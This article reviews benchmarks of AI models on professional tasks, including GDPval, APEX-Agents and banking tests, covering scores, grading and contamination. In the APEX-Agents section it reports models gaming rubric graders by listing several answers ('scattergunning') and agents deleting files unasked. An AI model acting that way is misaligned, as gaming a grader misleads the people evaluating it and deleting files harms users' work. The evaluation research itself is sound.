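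The Decoder suggests that a neat layout impresses graders even when the content is no better, an advantage that disappears in plain text. That is plausible, but Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks also tend to come from different occupations, so some of the gap between formatted and plain-text results may reflect the kind of work rather than the format.

A separate experiment supports the view that layout matters. GPT-5 often produced files with obvious visual faults, and over half its PDFs contained stray black squares. OpenAI wrote a general prompt telling the model to convert its files to images, look at them and fix what was wrong. The model then checked its work this way in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with bad formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by five points. The prompt also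 asked for correct content and less padding, so better formatting may not explain the whole rise in the win rate.

Layout is part of the job, and a client may reject a deck with text running off the slides, however good the analysis is. The risk is that graders miss an error in a polished spreadsheet. They spent 109 minutes on average when they first assessed a task that takes a professional nearly seven hours, so they could not have redone every calculation.

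When Claude, Gemini and Grok lost, the most common reason was that they had not followed instructions. Gemini and Grok often failed to deliver a promised file, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. GPT-5 followed instructions best and lost mainly on formatting. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated. Win rates were highest on tasks that take a professional under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

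Deliverables that lost a comparison were often still usable. Other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables, and their most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In 23% of the ratings, they disagreed with the original grader and thought the model's version was better. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Roughly 3% were catastrophic, meaning that the work would be dangerous in real use, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or advised fraud. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so if the sample was typical, around 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use, including almost 2% that were catastrophic. The professionals' deliverables weren't rated this way, so it isn't known how many of them would have been judged unfit for use.

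### What a cheap first draft saves

OpenAI said at launch that frontier models could complete GDPval tasks about 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts. The figures include only the model's response time and the price of using it. OpenAI acknowledged that they leave out checking the work, fixing it and fitting it into the rest of a project.

The paper also estimates what happens if an expert checks the model's draft and does the whole task personally when the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is

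model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time.

On the public tasks, a professional takes an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review the model's deliverable. GPT-5 takes about four and a half minutes and has a win rate of 39%. The average time with GPT-5 is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which makes the expert 1.12 times faster. The same calculation for cost uses $361 for the professional's work and $86 for the review.

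| Model | Speed-up, no review | Speed-up, review and redo | Cost ratio, no review | Cost ratio, review and redo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 327× | 0.87× | 5,172× | 0.90× |
| o3 | 161× | 1.08× | 480× | 1.13× |
| GPT-5 | 90× | 1.12× | 474× | 1.18× |

A value below one means that checking the model's drafts takes more time than it saves, as it would have with GPT-4o. With these review times, a model needs a win rate of about 28% to break even. If the expert keeps asking GPT-5 for new drafts until one is good enough, the speed-up rises to 1.39×.

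By the same formula, the work would go about 2.3 times faster at GPT-5.5's 84.9%, if the model and review times stayed the same. A model that won every time would make it only 3.6 times faster because someone would still have to read each draft, so most of the claimed hundredfold gain depends on skipping the review.

The formula makes the savings look too small by counting every losing draft as worthless, although many were acceptable, and by assuming that the professional's own work needs no review. But it also leaves out the cost of a catastrophic error that the reviewer misses, and for a bank one such error could cost more than the model saves on many tasks.

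### Ranking models against each other: GDPval-AA

Outside testers have adapted the public tasks to avoid the cost of comparing each new model with a professional. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* runs every model on the 220 public tasks in the same harness, Stirrup, with web access and a command line. It compares the models' deliverables in blind pairs and converts the results into Elo ratings.

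In March 2026 GPT-5.4 led with an Elo rating of 1667, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 1633. On the usual Elo scale, a 34-point lead means the higher-rated model should win about 55% of comparisons between the two. In June Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first with 1890.

These comparisons don't include professionals' deliverables, so the ratings would be the same whether all the models were worse than a competent professional or all were better. To show parity, Artificial Analysis would have to add the professionals' deliverables to the comparisons. The ratings are useful for choosing between models, especially since each model works with the same tools. In OpenAI's 2025 study, by contrast, Claude worked through its consumer app, while OpenAI's models had a separate set of tools.

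### Public tasks and new ones

Since September 2025 anyone has been able to download the 220 public tasks, including companies that train models. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write tests and training data, has written 132 new tasks in the style of GDPval and runs models on both sets. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed these five models on 22 November 2026:

| Model | Public tasks | New tasks | Difference |
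|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9% | 76.4% | −9.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.3% | 75.8% | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.5% | 70.9% | −15.6 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 87.0% | 70.0% | −17.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | 68.7% | −17.9 |

Opus 5.5's 88.3% on Mercor's leaderboard and GPT-5.5's 84.9% probably measure different things, so the gap isn't good evidence that models have improved since April. Mercor doesn't explain on its leaderboard how it scores GDPval tasks. For Mercor's own test of office work, *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* uses the mean score. If Mercor does the same here, 88.3% means that Opus 5.5 met most of the rubric criteria on a typical task. It doesn't measure how often an expert would prefer the model's work to a professional's. Until Mercor publishes its method, its scores can be reliably compared only with each other.

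In Mercor's results, every model does worse on the new tasks. Contamination is one possible reason. OpenAI released the requests and files but not the professionals' deliverables, so a model could not have memorised the deliverables from that release. But a developer could train a model on the public tasks, and training helps. OpenAI trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether it could raise the model's GDPval performance, and the performance improved.

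The new tasks may also just be harder. Mercor has extended other public benchmarks in the same way, and some models scored much higher on its new questions for Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 44.9% to 70.7% and Claude Opus 5 from 52.0% to 61.0%. Contamination can't explain a higher score on questions a model has never seen, so the new questions must be easier for these models. Mercor evidently doesn't match its new questions to the old ones in difficulty. Since that extension was up to 26 points easier, the new tasks here could well be 12 points harder.

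The spread between models doesn't show whether contamination or difficulty is responsible either. The five models are within 2.4 points of each other on the public tasks and 7.7 points apart on the new ones. Contamination could produce this pattern if it affected some models more than others, but so could difficulty alone, because differences between models are harder to see on easy tasks.

Contamination would be easier to spot if two models swapped ranks, or if one model's score fell sharply while another's didn't. The second happened in Mercor's extension of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. Claude Fable 5 dropped from 95.9% on the public tasks to 78.7% on the new ones, while GPT-5.6 Terra went from 77.8% to 78.7%. If the new tasks were just harder, both scores should have fallen. Familiarity with the public tasks is a reasonable explanation for Fable 5's drop, but there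 were only 50 new tasks, so chance may have contributed.

GDPval seemed to have a similar case in September. Fable 5 scored 78.6% on the public tasks, the lowest of the five models Mercor listed, and 65.3% on the new ones, the highest. Opus 5 scored 85.6% and 62.9%. This could mean that the other models had an advantage on the public tasks that Fable 5 lacked, or that Mercor did not score all the models in the same way. On 24 August the highest public score on Mercor's *GDPval* page was 79.9%, and a week later four models were above 84%. One of them, Opus 4.8, had been available since at least early June. Mercor may have only just tested those models, or it may have changed its scoring and not yet rerun Fable 5. It also cut the number of public tasks from 220 to 213 between August and November.

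The gap has narrowed since then. From September to November, the top score on the new tasks rose from 65.3% to 76.4%, while the top public score rose only from 86.0% to 88.3%. Better models would produce this result if the public tasks were close to saturation, but so could training on similar material. Mercor sells training tasks written by the same network of experts, so it also has a commercial interest in showing that public tests are saturated and that new expert tasks are worth paying for.

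Some of the public tasks have also become easier because the events they ask about have since happened. A professional who wrote a forecast in 2025 had to estimate the outcome, while a newer model may have learned it in training or be able to look it up. This would help even a model that had never seen the task. Newer tasks give models less of this advantage, which could account for part of the gap.

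Testing an older model could help to separate these explanations. If its training ended before September 2025, it could not have included the public tasks, so without web access any drop in score from the public set to the new one would mostly reflect difficulty. Having professionals do both sets under the same conditions could also help. Mercor's list of leading models includes neither check. The new-task scores are still the better guide to how a model will handle an unfamiliar assignment, but the 12.5-point drop for Opus 5.5 can't be taken as a measure of contamination.

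## APEX-Agents: banking and consulting tasks in a simulated office

APEX-1, Mercor's first test of professional work, resembles ProfBench. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with 200 tasks in investment banking, management consulting, law and medicine. A model receives a request with about six source documents and writes a single reply. A panel of three LLM judges then marks the reply against a rubric of about 29 criteria. GPT-5 had the highest overall mean score in 2025, 64.2%, and scored 59.7% in banking and 64.8% in consulting. By 22 November 2026, the top mean score on Mercor's APEX-1 leaderboard had reached 81.1%.

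Fennelly and colleagues warn that a reply meeting 60% of the criteria doesn't have 60% of the value of a complete one, and may be useless. They also expect scores would fall if models had to find the documents themselves. In Mercor's next test, APEX-Agents, models must find the documents, and a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion.

### Building the office

Mercor created the simulated projects, which it calls worlds, by having teams of bankers, consultants or lawyers work on a client project for five to ten days (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026, *APEX-Agents*). Team members took on roles such as partner and analyst, and another expert played the client. They sent emails and messages, did research, and made spreadsheets, reports and slide decks. In one project, consultants plan a wellness company's expansion into foreign markets. The original test has 33 worlds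 with an average of 166 files each.

The agent can use mail, chat, a calendar, the usual office programs and a tool for running code. It can't search the web, so every model works from the same material. Epoch AI notes that the folders contain duplicate files and half-finished projects unrelated to the task. This is closer to office life than GDPval's tidy sets of files, though Epoch AI couldn't say how realistic this clutter is.

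Professionals then wrote 480 tasks set in these worlds, 160 each for banking, consulting and law. They estimated that an experienced colleague would need 1.8 hours per task on average. To check this, Mercor had other experts do 96 of the tasks from scratch. These experts took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimated 1.70 for the same tasks. They also found minor problems in about a tenth of the tasks, and Mercor fixed them. Vidgen and colleagues don't report how many of these experts' answers met the whole rubric, so there is no human pass rate to compare with the models'.

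### From a request to a verdict

Epoch AI summarises one banking task about a company that may become a real estate investment trust, or REIT. A REIT owns or finances property and, in the United States, pays little or no corporate tax if it distributes at least 90% of its taxable income to shareholders. The agent has to model these distributions and calculate their net present value, which is the value today of the future payments. It has the company's documents and a spreadsheet for the calculation, mixed in with files about unrelated companies.

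Suppose, to use invented figures, that the company will have taxable income of $100 million a year for five years and will distribute 90% of it, or $90 million a year, to shareholders. These payments are worth about $359 million today at a discount rate of 8% and about $350 million at 9%. If the partner on the project asked for 9% in an email, an agent that misses the email can do every other step correctly and still report the wrong figure.

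The rubrics are short, with about four criteria per task, and 92 of the 480 tasks have only one. Unlike in ProfBench, every criterion is something the answer must have. Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* describes a task with eight criteria. The agent edits an existing model of a merger and works out how much each company's shareholders would gain or lose under two bid premiums and two levels of cash payment. This produces four percentages for each company, and the agent fails the task if any of them is not correct to two decimal places.

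The consulting tasks can demand just as much precision. In an example from Mercor's *Best AI models for management consulting agents*, the agent must combine a chart of market shares with customer data and report three figures in a short message, with one rounded down to a whole percentage point and another given to the nearest dollar.

Most tasks end this way, with a message, and only 58 of the original 480 require the agent to create or edit a file. The test therefore measures whether a model can find the right inputs in a project folder and calculate the right answer. It provides little evidence about whether the model can produce a slide deck that a client would accept.

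### The first results

Each of eight models attempted every task eight times. These were the best five in January 2026:

| Model | Pass@1, all jobs | Pass@1, banking | Pass@1, consulting | Mean score | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 26.7% | 19.3% | 39.5% | 36.7% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 27.3% | 22.7% | 38.7% | 40.0% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 21.6% | 13.2% | 34.8% | 34.0% | 8.8% |
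| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 34.1% | 37.3% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 27.3% | 12.3% | 32.9% | 31.0% | 7.7% |

Mercor's way of writing the tasks probably lowered some of these scores. Task writers could test their drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them to be harder. Those three models scored within 0.1 points of one another, and Gemini 3 Pro scored below the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models that the writers did not use for this had a small advantage. This process may also have made the tasks harder for models than a typical day's work at a bank.

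Gemini 3 Flash also graded the answers, including its own. Mercor compared its grades with those of human experts on 747 criteria. The model wrongly failed 1.9% of the criteria that an answer had met and wrongly passed 1.3% of those it hadn't. On 84 criteria applied to its own answers, it made one mistake in its own favour. This small sample shows no sign of serious favouritism.

Every model failed all of a task's criteria in at least 40% of its runs, partly because so many tasks have only one or two criteria. In 36 of the 30,720 runs, an agent deleted files without being asked to, and GPT-5.2 deleted the most. These deletions would worry a bank more than a miscalculated financial ratio, since the rubric doesn't necessarily penalise them.

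In February Claude Opus 4.6 led with 30%, according to Epoch AI.

### Giving several answers at once

Mercor's *Gemini 3.5 Flash tops all APEX-Agents leaderboards* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash took the lead later in 2026 with a Pass@1 of 49.6%. But Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* then announced Claude Opus 5 as the new leader with only 43.5%. Mercor had probably withdrawn Gemini's score by then.

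In early July, Mercor discovered that some models were raising their scores by hedging, and it removed or withheld their results. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) call this "scattergunning" in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*. A model scatterguns when it gives several answers even though the files in its world point to exactly one.

Listing several answers could raise an agent's score under the original criteria, because they checked only whether the correct information was present. In the REIT example, the criterion might be that the answer states a value of $350 million. An agent that hasn't found the partner's email could pass by writing that the distributions are worth $359 million at 8% or $350 million at 9%. If it thought both rates equally likely and picked one, it would pass half the time. A task with two such choices has four possible answers, so picking one at random would succeed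 a quarter of the time, while listing all four would always succeed. But a banker who received four valuations would still have to work out which one to use.

Mercor had worried about something similar in 2025, when Fennelly and colleagues used the same word for long, rambling replies to APEX-1 that happened to cover many criteria. They tested whether longer replies scored higher and found that length explained only 2% of the variation in scores. That test would not detect the later problem, because adding a second valuation to a short message barely changes its length.

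Bennett and colleagues accept that hedging can be an honest response to missing information. They found that some of the original tasks were not specific enough. The agents were also told that they could not ask for clarification, so an agent that faced a real ambiguity could only guess or list the possibilities. An analyst who had two possible valuations and couldn't reach the partner before a deadline might reasonably send both and explain the difference.

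Mercor replies that professionals usually have to commit to one answer. A banker who models a leveraged buyout, a purchase financed mainly with debt, doesn't normally submit one version based on the mean of some comparison figures and another based on the median. This argument is convincing when the firm has a convention that the analyst could have looked up, but less so when no convention exists, because a confident guess then hides something the client ought to know. Often the most useful answer would give one figure, state the assumption behind it and show how much the result would change under another. Whether this counts as good practice or as hedging depends on the test's judge.

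### Version 1.1

Mercor released a revised test on 8 September 2026. It has 240 tasks, 80 for each job. Mercor's experts selected the tasks and audited them three times. The first two audits made sure that each task had one correct answer, and the third made sure that the files gave agents a fair chance of finding it. When a task was ambiguous, Mercor usually left the request unchanged and put the missing preference in an email, a spreadsheet or another document. In the agents' instructions, Mercor now says that the files and messages may contain such information and warns against a scattergun approach.

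Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* reports 31 worlds, two fewer than before because two banking worlds were removed. The number of criteria per task is almost unchanged at just under four.

The revised test also has a new judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Mercor's researchers labelled 1,407 rubric items from 337 runs by hand. They refined the judge's instructions with GEPA, an automated method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that work best, then tested the result on 354 labelled items they had held back. The judge gives zero for any criterion on which the answer hedges, but can still give credit for the rest of the answer. It detected far more scattergunning than a judge without the special instructions, and was more accurate overall than the average of three independent human graders.

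But the new rule raised the share of correct items that the judge wrongly failed from 5.3% to 8.0%. Bennett and colleagues say that the difference between a hedge and a note in brackets is often subtle, so some of these errors may be on answers that commit to one figure and briefly mention another. A model can avoid that risk by never mentioning an alternative. The rule also gives zero to both a wrong guess and a hedge, so an unsure model scores no worse by sounding certain than by hedging.

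Errors at that rate could matter a lot under an all-pass rule. If the judge wrongly failed 8% of correct criteria at random, a perfect answer to a task with four criteria would pass only 72% of the time. But some models now pass more than 90% of the consulting tasks, so the judge must make far fewer mistakes on their answers. It probably errs mostly on borderline cases, which may have been common in the hand-labelled sample.

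Some older models' Pass@1 was more than 20% lower under the new judge than under one that ignored scattergunning, even though their instructions had warned them about it. For most of the newest models, Pass@1 did not drop.

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 49.6% on the original test but only 11.9% in banking and 19.7% in consulting on the new one. Bennett and colleagues don't say which models hedged, but such a large drop on clearer tasks suggests that hedging accounted for much of Gemini's earlier score. The model may also have lost points by missing instructions that Mercor had moved into the messages.

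### Better models or an easier test?

| Date in 2026 | Version | Top Pass@1, all jobs | Top Pass@1, banking | Top Pass@1, consulting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Original | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 27.3% (GPT-5 and GPT-5.2) | 22.7% (GPT-5.2) |
| February | Original | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6) | not reported | not reported |
| September | 1.1 | 68.6% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 71.3% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 80.0% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
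| November | 1.1 | 84.2% (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 86.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 95.3% (Gemini 4 Neon) |

The September figure for all jobs is from the launch of version 1.1. The banking and consulting figures are from later that month, after Mercor had added more models.

Every figure in the table is a Pass@1 score, although the sources don't always make this clear. Epoch AI's review doesn't label the February score, but Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents* gives Pass@1 as the test's headline metric. Mercor's November leaderboard is also unlabelled, and the Q&A below it calls mean score the primary metric. But a chart labelled Pass@1 in Mercor's *APEX newsletter* gives Gemini 4 Argon the same 82.4%, so the leaderboard must also use Pass@1.

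The choice between mean score and Pass@1 matters less than it did in January, when Gemini 3 Flash's mean score was more than 15 points above its Pass@1. In September, Gemini 3.7 Flash's mean score in banking was 77.1%, about six points above its Pass@1, and Claude Opus 5.5's mean score in consulting was 84.7%, about five points above its Pass@1.

Scores rose between February and September partly because the models improved and partly because the test changed. Bennett and colleagues say that clearer tasks raised scores overall. Mercor ran Claude Opus 5 on both versions, and it scored 43.5% across all three jobs on the original test and 66.6% in banking on version 1.1. The comparison is rough because the second score covers only one job, but it suggests that the revision added around 20 points to the score of a strong model that did not rely on hedging.

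Most of the rise in the top score, from Opus 5's 43.5% before the revision to Fable 5.1's 68.6% after it, therefore comes from the changes to the test. The two models are close on the new version. Opus 5 has the higher mean score in banking, 70.8% to 66.7%, and Fable 5.1 leads in consulting, 79.9% to 74.9%.

Artificial Analysis, which is separate from Mercor, runs models three times on each of 452 of the original tasks. In late November 2026, Qwen4 Max had the top Pass@1 in Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, at 59.1%. Mercor's best result on the full original set in January was 24.0%. Models have therefore improved greatly on the old tasks too, although the true gain may differ somewhat from the gap between these scores because the two testers use different harnesses.

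Qwen3.8 Max scored 42.4% on the same list. On version 1.1, Mercor lists a model with the same name at 64.2% in banking. The two may be different releases, but the gap is again around 20 points.

However, the Artificial Analysis scores are an imperfect measure of ability on the old tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash is still second there, at 47.1%, close to its original score on Mercor's leaderboard. This suggests that Artificial Analysis still gives credit for hedged answers, so some of Qwen4 Max's 59.1% could also come from hedging. The models that lead Mercor's list are also missing from the top three, probably because Artificial Analysis no longer includes the test in its main index and hasn't run it on those models.

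The top score rose by almost 16 points in 11 weeks between September and November, and Claude Fable improved from 68.6% to 80.1% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. The tasks and the judge stayed the same, so these gains must come from the models. The order at the top is less certain, because Gemini 4 Carbon's 84.2% has a margin of error of 4.3 points, and the scores of Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.2 both fall within it.

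Some of the improvement could come from training on the test. Mercor published the original tasks in January with the experts' reference answers, and it has done the same for version 1.1. That makes memorised answers a greater risk than with GDPval. Mercor forbids developers to train on the tasks, but it can't easily tell whether they have. For GDPval, it published a set of new tasks for comparison, but it hasn't done so for APEX-Agents. Without one, nobody can say how well the November models would do on an unfamiliar project.

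### Banking and consulting compared

In January the best banking score was almost five points above the best consulting score, but by November the best consulting score was eight points ahead. The gap is smaller for a single model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 91.9% in consulting and 86.9% in banking. Each field has only 80 tasks, so a banking score near 87% has a margin of error of about seven points, and this five-point difference could be due to chance.

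The reversal may also reflect which tasks Mercor kept. In version 1.1, a quarter of the banking tasks require a file, but only four of the 80 consulting tasks do. In the original test, the three best models scored five to seven points lower on tasks that required a file. Banking tasks average about three criteria and consulting tasks more than four, but a single figure in a banking task can depend on many earlier steps.

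A score of 95% in consulting reflects performance on a narrow part of the job. Of the 160 original consulting tasks, 35 involved comparing scenarios, 31 analysing surveys or interviews, and 26 benchmarking a company against its competitors. Only five required strategy recommendations. In banking, 46 tasks were sensitivity analyses (which show how a result changes with its assumptions), 42 were discounted cash flow valuations, and three involved market research.

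Before building the test, Mercor asked 227 professionals how they spent their time. Banking analysts spent 47% of their working time on core activities, and 36% of that went to financial modelling and quantitative analysis. The banking tasks mostly cover these two activities, which take up about 17% of an analyst's working time. Quantitative analysis took up about 8% of consultants' time. The rest included meetings, presentations, research and contact with clients. An agent that did all the calculations could still save an analyst a lot of time, but someone would have to decide what to ask it and check the result.

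### Solving a task once and solving it every time

GPT-5.2's results from January show how inconsistent a model can be. In eight attempts at each task, it solved 40% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time, so the outcome varied from one attempt to the next on 29% of the tasks.

GPT-5.2 could reliably do some of the tasks and reliably failed many others. If it had instead had the same 23% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have solved 88% of the tasks at least once and almost none of them all eight times. A bank could in principle learn which tasks the model reliably solves and delegate only those, but the 29% that it solved on some attempts but not others are harder to manage. An analyst who tries one of these tasks once and gets a correct answer may wrongly conclude that the model can be trusted with it.

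On version 1.1, Bennett and colleagues found a larger gap between Pass@4 and Pass^4 than on the original test. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent model in September, solving 56.3% of the tasks in all four attempts. Other models with a similar Pass@1 had a higher Pass@4, so they solved more tasks at least once but were less reliable.

One reason for the variation is that models didn't always look for missing instructions. An agent would find the convention it needed in the messages in one run, then not search at all in another run of the same task. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the project's communications in 93.1% of its runs. Claude models searched slightly less often but generally made better use of what they found, and Fable 5.1's Pass@1 on a task was 24.3% higher when it searched.

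Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched in only about 15% of runs, despite being told in their instructions that the files and messages might contain relevant information. When Kimi K3 did search, its Pass@1 rose by 29.7%, the largest gain of any model. It could evidently use the information it found, so it probably failed many tasks that it could have solved by searching. A firm might fix much of this by requiring the agent to check the project's messages before it starts work. That would not help where a colleague knows the convention but has never written it down, but version 1.1 does not test this case because every answer can be found in the files.

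## Financial analysis: from CFA papers to complete banking deliverables

APEX-Agents mostly tests the calculations in a banker's job. Other finance tests range from professional exams to complete sets of files that take a junior banker up to 21 hours to prepare. A few models have taken several of these tests, so we can check how well passing an exam predicts the other results.

### Passing the exams

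The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) is a widely recognised qualification for investment professionals. Candidates take three exams. Level I has standalone multiple-choice questions, Level II has multiple-choice questions about case studies, and Level III adds written answers and focuses on portfolio management.

*Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on eight mock papers with 980 questions in total. The Level I and II papers came from the CFA Institute, which runs the exams. The Level III papers came from AnalystPrep, a company that sells practice material, and may be easier or harder than the real ones.

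| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.9% | 69.9% | 65.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5 | 96.7% | 94.3% | 75.0% | 71.8% |
| Grok 4 | 95.9% | 86.4% | 78.0% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 92.6% | 86.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.6% | 93.2% | 81.8% | 92.0% |

Each figure is the better of two results, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-4 narrowly failed Level III, and the four newer models passed all three levels. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) notes that the CFA Institute doesn't publish its pass marks, which may vary slightly between papers. Patel and colleagues used estimates of 70%, 60% and 63% for the three levels, plus a minimum for each topic at Levels I and II. The newer models beat the overall marks by at least ten points, so they would still have passed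 if those marks had been slightly higher.

These models made almost no mistakes in quantitative methods but more in ethics. Grok 4 got 11 of the 24 ethics questions at Level II wrong. In one case study, an analyst and a supervisor build a portfolio model for their own use, show it to their employer, who has no need for it, and then sell it to someone else. GPT-5 named the relevant rules and concluded that both had broken them by not getting written consent first. According to the official answer, neither had, because they had offered the model to the firm and told it about the sale. GPT-5's mistake was in applying the rules to the facts, which more knowledge of finance would not necessarily fix.

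Patel and colleagues had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, grade the written answers against AnalystPrep's rubric. They warn that LLM judges tend to give long answers higher scores. Gemini 3.0 Pro's written score rose from 86.6% to 92.0% when it was prompted to reason step by step, and some of that gain may come from length alone.

*Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of grading with a human's. The study tested 23 models on AnalystPrep's Level III material, and both GPT-4.1 and a certified human grader marked every answer to 43 written questions. The human gave 5.6 points more on average. GPT-4.1 was told to grade strictly, which may explain part of the difference.

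The two graders also ranked different models first. GPT-4.1 gave o4-mini 83.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 75.2%, while the human gave o4-mini 79.9% and Gemini 83.2%. GPT-4.1 graded its own answers most harshly, giving them 54.4% where the human gave 68.5%, so self-preference doesn't explain the pattern. The leading models passed under either grader, but a lead of a few points on the written part could easily disappear under a different grader.

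### PRBench-Finance: questions without answer options

A client who asks for financial advice doesn't supply three possible answers. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, describe a Scale AI benchmark for such questions in finance and law. It has 1,100 tasks and 19,356 rubric criteria, written by 182 professionals. The finance part, PRBench-Finance, has 600 of the tasks and 10,264 of the criteria. (An unrelated benchmark for physics is also called PRBench.)

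The finance writers had a master's degree, a CFA qualification or at least six years' experience. They wrote questions that they or their clients would want answered, such as how to structure a cross-border acquisition or how to divide an investment budget after a jump in interest rates. About 30% of the tasks are conversations with several exchanges, and the model must answer the last message.

Each rubric has 10 to 30 criteria, which can add up to ten points for a useful statement and subtract up to ten for a harmful or irrelevant one. A tax answer might lose points for discussing a section of the tax code that doesn't apply. ProfBench has no such deductions, so a model can add doubtful material to its report with little risk to its score.

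The best score on all 600 finance tasks was 51%, and the best on a hard subset of 300 was 39%. GPT-5 and the more expensive GPT-5 Pro led. Akyürek and colleagues built the hard subset from the tasks on which the tested models had scored lowest, which partly explains the lower score. If the same model led on both sets, it scored about 63% on the easier half, close to GPT-5's 63.7% on ProfBench's finance tasks.

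Models often made wrong financial judgments. They also reached correct conclusions through reasoning that was incomplete or hard to follow. Suppose a model advises a company to borrow rather than issue shares, which is right at today's interest rates. If the model doesn't state the rate it assumed, the company can't tell when the advice stops being right. PRBench-Finance has a separate category of criteria for whether others could check the reasoning.

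Web search didn't reliably help. On the hard subset, it lowered GPT-5's score from 39.4% to 38.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 26.6% to 20.7%. Akyürek and colleagues think the models relied on what they found instead of working out a coherent answer. The question writers had designed the questions to need no outside sources.

The judge, again o4-mini, agreed with experts about as often as two experts agreed with each other. But the experts agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.59, compared with 0.91 on a similar measure for ProfBench's experts. The verdict on a single PRBench answer therefore depends more on who grades it than a ProfBench verdict does.

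### Building a test with investment bankers

The answers in PRBench-Finance are still only text. In *Evaluating Frontier Agents on End-to-End Investment Banking Workflows*, Lau, Wei and colleagues worked with 175 investment bankers on a test that requires finished files. An agent receives a request from a senior banker and has access to a data room, a folder of documents about a company or deal. It can also use FactSet, a market data service, and EDGAR, the US securities regulator's database of company filings. It must produce what a junior banker would, including financial models, slide decks, reports and summary emails. Some tasks took bankers up to eight hours. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of eight models, with a success rate of 33.8%.

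In April 2026 the same team, based mainly at Handshake AI, released a larger version called BankerToolBench (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026). Handshake AI supplies experts to AI developers for training and testing models, so like Mercor it has a commercial interest in showing where models still need expert help. BankerToolBench has 100 tasks, which took bankers five hours on average and 21 at most. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.3%, but that score includes partial credit, so it can't be compared with the earlier success rate.

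To choose the tasks, the team asked bankers how often they did each kind of work and how long it took. Financial modelling accounts for 37 tasks, valuation and pricing for 30, and client material for 27. The most common specific type is the discounted cash flow valuation, with 18 tasks. The work must include a spreadsheet in 86 tasks and a slide deck in 51.

Each task comes from a job that its writer had once done at a bank. The writer did the job again with the tools available to the agents, compared the result with an AI agent's attempt, and then wrote a rubric. At least three other bankers reviewed everything. The rubrics average 150 criteria, weighted from 1 (minor) to 10 (critical). As in ProfBench, a score is the share of points earned. Seeing an agent's attempt helped the writers notice mistakes they might not have anticipated, but it may also have skewed the rubrics toward that agent's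 particular weaknesses.

The judge is itself an agent, built on Gemini 3 Flash, that opens the files and inspects individual cells, so it can distinguish formulas from typed-in numbers that look identical. On 1,356 criteria that bankers had also graded, the judge matched their grades 88.2% of the time, while two bankers agreed with each other 84.6% of the time. Its mistakes were mostly lenient. It passed 93% of the criteria that the bankers considered met and 19% of those they considered unmet. At those rates, a score of 58% means that roughly 53% of the criteria were actually met.

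### What bankers would send

GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 58.1%, ahead of GPT-5.2 (56.1%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (53.6%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (53.2%). The older Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.4% and 29.4%. GPT-5.4 met all the critical criteria on only 2% of the tasks, and no other model did so on more than 1%.

Bankers also rated files by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 without using the rubrics. They could rate a file as unusable, needing major rework, needing moderate edits, needing light edits, or ready to send to a boss as it was. None of the 172 ratings was in the last category. Lau and colleagues describe this as 0% of the work being ready for clients, which understates how poorly the models did, because a boss would normally check the work before any client saw it.

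The Decoder's headline *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* overstates how many people judged the outputs. The 502 bankers include everyone who answered a survey, gave an interview or helped write tasks, but only 21 rated the files. The Decoder also reports that more than half of the bankers would have used the AI's work as a starting point. This is compatible with finding none of the outputs ready, since a flawed draft can still save time.

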